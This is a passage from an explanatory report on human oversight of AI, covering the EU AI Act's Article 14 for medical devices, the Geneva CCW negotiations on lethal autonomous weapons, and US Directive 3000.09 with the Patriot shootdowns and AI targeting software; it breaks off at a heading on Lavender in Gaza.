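Under current law, Article 14 will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. Regulators explained how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together in MDCG 2025-6, a list of questions and answers. The European Commission announced it on 19 June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work together, endorsed it jointly with the AI Act's board of national representatives. It is not legally binding (MDCG, 2025).

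The AI Act's high-risk category covers AI in devices of class IIa and above, so it includes the brain-scan software. It does not cover devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house rules. The AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the assessment follows the MDR's procedure. An independent notified body therefore takes part in assessing the brain-scan software, whereas the maker of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own product. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body checks the technical documentation of only a representative sample.

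The most useful idea from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) is that human oversight can count as a risk control, subject to the order of priority in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A manufacturer would then have to look for a safer design before relying on an alarm, and consider both before relying on instructions in the manual. This would make Article 14 of the AI Act considerably stricter for medical devices than its wording alone does.

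MDCG says the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. A surgeon who stops the robot after it has opened a blood vessel, but before it has closed it, could do more harm than by letting it continue. Elsewhere in the guidance, MDCG says systems should respond to the human operator and have built-in limits they cannot override. The manufacturer has to reconcile these aims in its risk assessment by working out when an override is safe.

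MDCG also warns against confusing the MDR's "user" with the AI Act's "deployer". The user is the professional or layperson who handles the device. For the brain-scan software, the radiologist is the user and the hospital is the deployer. The MDR requires the manufacturer to consider what the radiologist knows and might get wrong, and Article 26 of the AI Act adds duties for the hospital towards the people who oversee the software.

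The guidance also helps clarify whether a provider must test if overseers notice errors, which Article 14 leaves open. According to MDCG, the AI Act requires manufacturers to validate high-risk medical AI for human oversight as well as accuracy. The summative usability test they already use is suitable, provided that it includes wrong outputs. A notified body could ask how many of the bleeds missed by the AI were found by the radiologists. However, MDCG does not set a minimum, and a manufacturer might argue that validating oversight means only checking that the controls work.

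Devices that work without a clinician, such as ChestLink, can probably comply with Article 14 too, because it does not require anyone to approve each result. The hospital could have a radiologist reread a random sample of the X-rays that the software cleared, and switch the software off if too many were abnormal. The manufacturer would have to build the tools for this and explain in the instructions how to use them.

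### The proposal to take devices largely out of the AI Act

All of this could change before Article 14 applies to any device. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations, which European Parliament (2025) summarises as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. According to the opening pages of the proposal, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized.

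The most important change for human oversight is that the Commission wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, but not to those covered by the laws in Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that, after the move, particular high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission later adopted an act applying them. The Commission would also update the MDR's own Annex I to take account of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

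The case for this is reasonable. The MDR already requires risk management, clinical evidence and attention to use errors, and its order of risk controls is more specific than much of Article 14. A small manufacturer with one product might better spend its money on a larger usability test than on describing the same safeguards for two laws.

But the MDR does not expressly require that a clinician be able to disregard an output or remain aware of automation bias, and whether these requirements returned would depend on what the Commission later adopted. Hospitals could also lose their duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, which have no real equivalent in the MDR because it mainly addresses manufacturers. The German Medical Association (2026) therefore asked lawmakers in July to delete the change. Failing that, it wants them to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the MDR,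 together with Article 26. This would give manufacturers a single law to follow and keep hospitals responsible for the people who oversee the systems.

Parliament and the Council had argued about this earlier in 2026, while negotiating the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. Medical Device Network reports that a large majority in Parliament voted on 26 March to move devices to Section B, and quotes one observer who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed, which the industry association MedTech Europe reported with some disappointment. The political agreement of 7 May left devices under the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

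On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform, largely keeping the Commission's proposal but adding some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German inspection association TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association has a commercial interest in the outcome because its members include organisations that carry out such checks, but its objection suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B.

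Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the committee's proposal can become law, and the Council insisted on parallel rules only seven months ago. If they do not agree in time, Article 14 will apply directly to AI devices in August 2028. Manufacturers now designing these devices have to plan for both outcomes.

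## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, so governments that want common rules for autonomous weapons have to negotiate them elsewhere. Since 2014 they have done most of this work in Geneva, under a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

### The forum and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals with weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, for example on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which to join. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add it as another protocol.

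In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of government experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on LAWS, "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that rejected one. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in that time. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. He called the text a "best guess" in a briefing (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

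The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Liu (2026) points out in *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* that negotiators of the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons needed only a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. In Geneva, even the rules of procedure can depend on one government's agreement. When the group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia warned that its agreement to those rules would lapse if non-governmental organisations made accusations against member states, according to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

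Liu explains why opponents of a treaty had reason not to veto the whole text. If the group had failed, treaty supporters could have declared the CCW deadlocked and moved to the UN General Assembly or to a conference of their own, where nobody would have a veto. An agreed text would keep the subject in Geneva. Liu therefore expected Israel, Russia and the United States to accept a set of elements and even a new mandate for the group, as long as the mandate did not extend to negotiating a treaty.

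### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgement"

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out a person who only presses a button, as it later was in data protection guidance. European regulators could write that guidance without every company's agreement, whereas new CCW rules need the agreement of states. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article that supports regulation, gives two reasons why a binding duty to keep meaningful human control is so hard to write into CCW law: it requires new diplomatic language, and states are reluctant to give up the military advantages of autonomy.

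By 2025, the chair's rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined the campaigners' word, "control", with "judgement", the word in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. "Context-appropriate" was a concession to states that reject a single standard for all weapons. They have a point, since a system that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But the phrase does not specify how much control either needs. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

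The order of the two terms then changed. In August 2026 the United Kingdom supported "control and human judgement", according to the United Nations transcript, because states put in place measures to control their systems, while the human still exercises judgement and answers to the law. The African Group wanted judgement to come first and inform control. The order could matter in practice because a government that begins with control can point to limits that engineers built into the weapon, while one that begins with judgement has to name a person who thought about the particular attack.

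The British order seems to have prevailed. Türkiye used it in its statement just before the adoption, and so did the chair when presenting the adopted report a week later. Neither included "context-appropriate". Negotiators had stopped using "meaningful" well before that, and the programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, has kept the old phrase. It appears in the full title of the ICRC's November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

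### What the December 2025 draft asks of a commander

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the best source for what negotiators meant by control. Under this draft, human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of LAWS complies with international law. States "should" ensure this judgement and control through measures that include the five listed in the draft.

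1. **A responsible chain of command.** A human has to assess the legal obligations that apply, in particular with regard to what happens when the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The state must also ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Somebody identifiable therefore answers for the attack, but the draft does not specify who in the chain makes the assessment.

2. **Limits on the operation.** The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects "adequately". They can do so by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.

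3. **No significant change of mission without a human.** The system must not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly by itself, including through machine learning during the mission. A drone sent to attack radars may not conclude in flight that the lorries parked next to them are targets too.

4. **Deactivation.** States should ensure that people can switch the weapon off in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer is enough, and nobody needs a radio link to the weapon.

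5. **A defined perimeter.** The weapon should operate only inside a set area and attack only military objects. This partly repeats the limits on the operation, but it adds a restriction on what the weapon may hit.

No measure requires a person to approve each strike, which follows almost directly from the definition of LAWS. If an operator had to approve every target, the weapon would no longer select and engage targets without human intervention, so the measures would not apply to it.

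People therefore exercise nearly all of this control before launch, when they choose the weapon, the targets, the area and the time. During the attack, they may have a way to stop the weapon, or only a timer, so a general can comply with the draft without being in the loop or even on it. Afterwards, states must have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

The draft also calls for states to prevent or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most research on the bias concerns people who read a machine's output and decide whether to accept it, but there may be no such person once a LAWS is in flight. Any bias would then have to arise among the people planning the attack, who might trust the weapon to recognise a target because it performed well on a test range.

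### A radar, a small area and two hours

In *Target profiles*, a paper for Article 36, Moyes (2020) describes how such weapons generally work. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and the weapon analyses the data and applies force if certain conditions are met. This happens without human involvement, inside an "envelope" of time and space. The people who launch the weapon know the envelope and the conditions, but not exactly what it will hit or when.

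In an invented case, an army wants to fly helicopters through a valley where the enemy has air defence radars. A commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. It may attack only one type of military radar, which it recognises by its signal. It must stay inside a 10-by-10-kilometre square, and if it finds nothing within two hours, it crashes into an empty field without exploding. It has one warhead, so it can attack only once. Nobody confirms the target, because the enemy will probably jam the radio link.

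This weapon is a LAWS because the commander named only a category of target and the drone determines which radar to hit. If the commander's staff had chosen three particular radar vehicles that morning and sent the drone against those, the attack would probably fall outside the definition.

Before launch, the commander has to anticipate several things:

- **What else could match.** A civilian weather radar should have a different signal, but the commander needs test results showing that the drone can tell them apart. A friendly unit nearby might use the same model as the enemy.
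- **Who could be near a radar.** IHL forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The drone cannot weigh this. The commander therefore has to consider every place in the square where a radar could stand, including the car park of the clinic.
- **What could change within two hours.** A radar can drive into a village, its crew can surrender, or a column of refugees can stop beside it.
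- **What happens if the drone fails.** It might lose its way, miss, or come down in a field that is no longer empty.

The time limit is more important than it looks. Suppose that in a square of this size, something the commander did not foresee, such as the column of refugees, makes an attack on a radar unlawful about once every 50 hours. If these events occur at random, at a rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one within t hours is

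1 − e^(−rt).

With r = 1/50 and t = 2, the chance is about 4%. It would be 38% if the drone flew for 24 hours, and about 15% if it flew for two hours but searched an area four times as large, with four times as many such events. These are the chances that a dangerous situation arises, not that the drone attacks during one. They still show why a limit on time or area counts as human control even though nobody is watching. The commander judged the valley as it looked before launch, and the limits make it more likely that the valley is still reasonably close to what the commander assessed.

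The limit on engagements restricts how many times a weapon can repeat the same error. If a drone's software mistakes a weather radar for a military one, a drone with a single warhead can attack only one wrong target, but twenty drones with the same software could attack twenty before anyone noticed.

The December draft prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A commander who does not know whether there are civilians in the valley therefore must not launch. For less extreme cases, the draft relies on the word "adequately", which is as vague as "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act. It does not specify whether a 4% or a 15% chance of a dangerous surprise is acceptable.

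### What changed between December and September

The chair issued a new version of the text on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft report in July. Another revision followed on 3 September, and the group adopted its final report (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) late the next day. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the June text in detail. Human Rights Watch listed the main losses in the final text, and the chair explained many of the late changes to delegations. Together, these accounts show what happened to the most important provisions.

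| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the human | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement | Control and human judgement |
| Law that this role serves | International law, in particular IHL | International law, including IHL | IHL |
| Change of mission parameters by the system | No "significant" change without a human | Kept | No "material" change without a human |
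| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed | Apparently still absent |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Kept | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | Included | Removed |
| Making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required | Removed |
| Knowledge of the system | Capabilities and limitations "are understood" | Similar | Use and effects "can be understood" |

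The December draft did not mention predictability or explainability, and observers at a January consultation regretted the absence of predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026). By June, the text included both predictability and explainability. The ICRC considered them essential to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and Mexico welcomed them on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Two days later, they were no longer in the text. Commanders lost a useful requirement that the June text had contained, but on this point they were no worse off than under the December draft.

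In the radar example, the requirement would have given the commander a right to better evidence. A "reliable" drone would need a known error rate, and a "traceable" one would keep records that investigators could use to work out why it attacked the weather radar. Without these words, a state can still demand reliability and traceability from its suppliers, but the text gives it less reason to.

The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" attracted less attention but may be just as important. On 3 September the chair justified it by saying that understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. This is true, but an army could satisfy the new wording by writing a good manual, even if the commander never read it.

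The chair also explained the decision to delete the paragraph on manufacturing and transfers. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. The chair therefore left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this decision. Replacing words such as "substantially" with "material", which the chair considered clearer, probably makes little difference to people who program drones.

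Narrowing the reference from international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) affects weapons used outside ordinary combat. Human rights law generally permits the police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and a border force could buy the same drones as the army. In a United Nations transcript, the chair's summary of the adopted report refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be slightly broader than IHL but would still not cover policing.

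Some provisions did not become weaker. In December, the text said that states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Türkiye's statement indicates that the paragraph now uses "must", although Türkiye reads this as covering only states that already have such a duty. The limits on targets, time and area also seem to have survived. The chair described one measure in the 3 September draft as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, which had recommended limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

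According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design. A medical device manufacturer can reduce its legal duties by declaring a narrower intended purpose, but an arms manufacturer could not take a drone with a warhead out of the Geneva definition by describing it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

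Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on the changes that weakened the text. The group campaigns for a treaty, so it is likely to be critical, but Austria's account is similar. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The public statements by Russia and the United States on 3 September were much milder. Russia welcomed a step towards consensus but wanted further "fine-tuning". The United States called its remaining concerns a technical exercise to ensure that the text stated existing law correctly and did not present anything else as law.

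### Whether existing law is enough

The American concern leads to the main disagreement in Geneva, which is whether human control is a new obligation or only describes what IHL already requires.

Türkiye gave the most detailed version of the second view. It applied its condition that the elements create no new obligations to the references to control and human judgement. It also did not accept that the text's "must" clauses reflect settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on precautions in attack. Türkiye stated that the limit on changing mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised earlier. It also did not want the report read as requiring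 states to share source code or training data.

Russia goes further and sees no convincing argument for any additional restrictions. It told the September meeting that LAWS have big advantages and can reduce the harm done in war. For example, a drone that attacks only radars may kill fewer people than an artillery barrage on the same hillside. But this is at least as good an argument for using such a weapon under tight limits as for having no common limits. Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026).

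They are right that IHL already covers much of the radar example. A commander who launches without any idea of who is in the valley breaks the law with or without a new treaty. Less clear cases are harder. One army might let the drone search for two hours and another for two weeks, and both governments could call their control adequate. If control adds nothing to existing law and each state decides for itself what that law requires, other states have little basis for challenging either government.

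The ICRC wants two additional rules because it does not think restating IHL is enough. One would prohibit LAWS that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A sensor that recognises a human shape would also have to recognise whether the person was a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

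The other rule would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes, but that use can end at any time. The ICRC's example is a bus that carried soldiers and has since gone back to carrying civilians. A person might notice the change, but a drone searching for that bus would not detect it. The ICRC treats the December draft's restriction to military objects as an earlier version of this rule and wants it restored.

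The loitering munition in the valley would be legal under both proposals, provided that the commander had done the required work before launch. Its target is military by nature, and it strikes when it detects a radar signal, not a person. The explosion would probably kill the radar's crew, but the ICRC's ban depends on what triggers the weapon.

Some delegations would prohibit more. Sri Lanka supported an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See wanted to ban those and any autonomous weapon whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. The second ban would be far stricter than IHL, which permits such losses if they are not excessive, and it would rule out many attacks on radars near towns.

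Campaigners and a growing number of governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty from the existing text, even though they found it too weak. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such states in August. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the 128 members of the CCW. A year earlier, 42 states had jointly stated that they were ready to negotiate. The chair argued for speed because technology would otherwise advance faster than the talks, and Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not settle anything.

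Seventy of the 128 members is a majority, though short of the 86 needed for two-thirds, but under a consensus rule a majority has no more formal power than a minority. The rule has frustrated campaigners for years. After a session in 2024, Varella (2024) titled an editorial in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* "The Minority Wins Again at the CCW".

Supporters could leave Geneva and negotiate a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with landmines. Liu warns that they might lose states that would accept a treaty only within the CCW, as well as undecided states such as France and Singapore. The countries that most want to keep their autonomous weapons could also refuse to join. A treaty without them might still create pressure, but it would not limit how long their drones may search an area.

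### The November 2026 decision

The Review Conference, where the CCW's members decide on future work, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Members already had two proposals for a treaty, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries from different regions had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of those talks. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Løvold took the vote as evidence of broad political support for international controls, but voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

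The conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).

This is close to what Liu predicted in August. Opponents of a treaty kept the talks in Geneva without agreeing that the talks would produce one. Supporters got two more years, a text to work on, and a chance to restore the provisions they lost in September. If they succeed and the group is ready to recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any member can still block it.

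## US policy on weapon autonomy and AI-assisted targeting

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so apart from the law of war, the main limits on American systems are the Pentagon's own rules in Directive 3000.09. These rules go well beyond the Geneva text on testing and internal approval, but they are about as permissive as that text on whether anyone must approve a strike.

### Three classes of weapon

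The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An operator selects the targets or "specific target groups" of a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

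A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model are not. The drone in the hypothetical valley may attack any radar of one type, so it is autonomous. If the commander sent it against three particular radar vehicles, it would be operating semi-autonomously. A drone that can operate in either way still falls under the stricter rules for autonomous weapons.

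The boundary can also become unclear during a mission. An article in Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's choice of target no longer applies.

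### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule governs design, a weapon can satisfy it even if nobody approves individual strikes. As in the Geneva draft, a commander can exercise that judgment before launch, and a general duty to approve each strike would contradict the definition of an autonomous weapon.

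The word "appropriate" sets no fixed level of control either. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This leaves outsiders with no standard for deciding that a given level was too low.

Even senior officers have misread the directive. In 2021, a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. According to Lawfare, people inside and outside the Pentagon also commonly make the mistake of thinking the directive bans certain kinds of weapons.

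A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of American practice, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the directive.

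### Testing, screens and training

Testers must try a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. After software changes, testers must check again that critical safety features still work.

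The weapon's controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must give feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, a requirement close to the one that negotiators in Geneva deleted in September. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must review that training periodically.

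An operator with this training should understand the weapon fairly well, but may not understand the target, because a screen can show that the drone is working perfectly without showing the clinic next to the radar. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise.

The directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It does not demand the lowest possible risk, which the Department of Defense points out would mean never firing. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

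### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Many autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. In the first, before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

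In the second review, before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. By then, tests must have "demonstrated" that the weapon, its controls and the training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. The reviewers could reasonably ask to see operators reject false targets, though the directive does not require this test. If the algorithms, the targets or the expected environment change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

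Four categories do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

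These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The radar-hunting drone is in none of the four categories, so it would need both approvals. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. No weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019, according to a congressional research report cited by Lawfare. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to help project managers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to give those managers "a green light".

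### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Oversight can fail even with trained people at the controls, as it did with the Patriot, an American air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

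A person was therefore in the loop and followed the procedure. The board found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were far too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The board also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

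On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crews saw what looked like a ballistic missile, but the track was false. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The operators could have stopped the system but did not realise it was about to fire.

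In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a Patriot once and the software had mistaken one in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who believed every alarm would therefore have been wrong almost half the time.

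The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and better information sharing between units. The crew had very little to check the symbol against, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

The directive now covers many of these weaknesses, and its definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction". But a Patriot defending a base in automatic mode under an operator's supervision seems to qualify for an exemption from senior review. The exemption is understandable, because people cannot approve every interception in a missile attack. It also means the three senior officials need not examine the type of weapon involved in these two accidents.

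Human judgment can fail without such software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire that wounded two Rangers. He would welcome AI that flags contradictions but wants people to decide whether to use lethal force in ground combat. He is more open to autonomy at high altitude, where there is less clutter. The Patriot crews' experience suggests caution there too, at least when many friendly aircraft are flying.

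### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A person can monitor and correct a system after a strike as well as before one, so the definition doesn't settle whether the Pentagon should keep, tighten or loosen its rule on human judgment.

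Critics feared that the Pentagon would loosen its directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had warned in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. But the directive stayed in force, and the Pentagon was still citing it in June. The background was a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

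A week after the president's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that recommends targets. He also asked how the Pentagon was guarding against enemies who might trick a hastily fielded system into killing the wrong people, and whether enemies might exploit such incidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases. The other questions concerned safeguards for civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and staff to reduce and respond to civilian harm, but none addressed how long a person should have to check a target.

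The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill is more specific than the directive about the means of human control, although it leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Liang, systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Near misses can reveal a problem like the Patriot's before anyone dies. The bill would write the senior review into law and give the Pentagon's operational testing office a larger role, although the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

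The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive, and it leaves the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate text does. As of the summer, the Senate text still had to pass the full chamber and survive negotiations with the House.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 version remains the latest public text, and people outside the Pentagon don't know what a new one would change. The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027. Pentagon leaders have set dates for nominating a commander and consulting Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

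### Software that proposes targets

The directive would normally not cover software that only recommends targets, such as a program that lists buildings for a pilot to bomb later that day. It covers a weapon's own functions for finding and ranking targets, but excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The pilot's bomb would count as semi-autonomous at most, because a person selected the target, even if that person accepted the program's suggestion after a few seconds.

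CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes to treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close part of the gap, but it would not cover a program that needs a click from a person who approves everything, as in the parcel manager's case but with much higher stakes.

The American military already uses such software routinely. Its Maven Smart System, a digital map and targeting platform, is in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets stayed the same, each remaining person would handle a hundred times as many. Some of the saving surely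 comes from eliminating tedious work, such as copying coordinates between programs. But some of the 1,980 people no longer involved might have noticed a mistake.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to give AI a larger role, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The text is not public. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a company blog post, quotes a passage about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The quotation does not establish this, because "actions" could include steps other than firing, such as moving a camera.

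#### Lavender in Gaza

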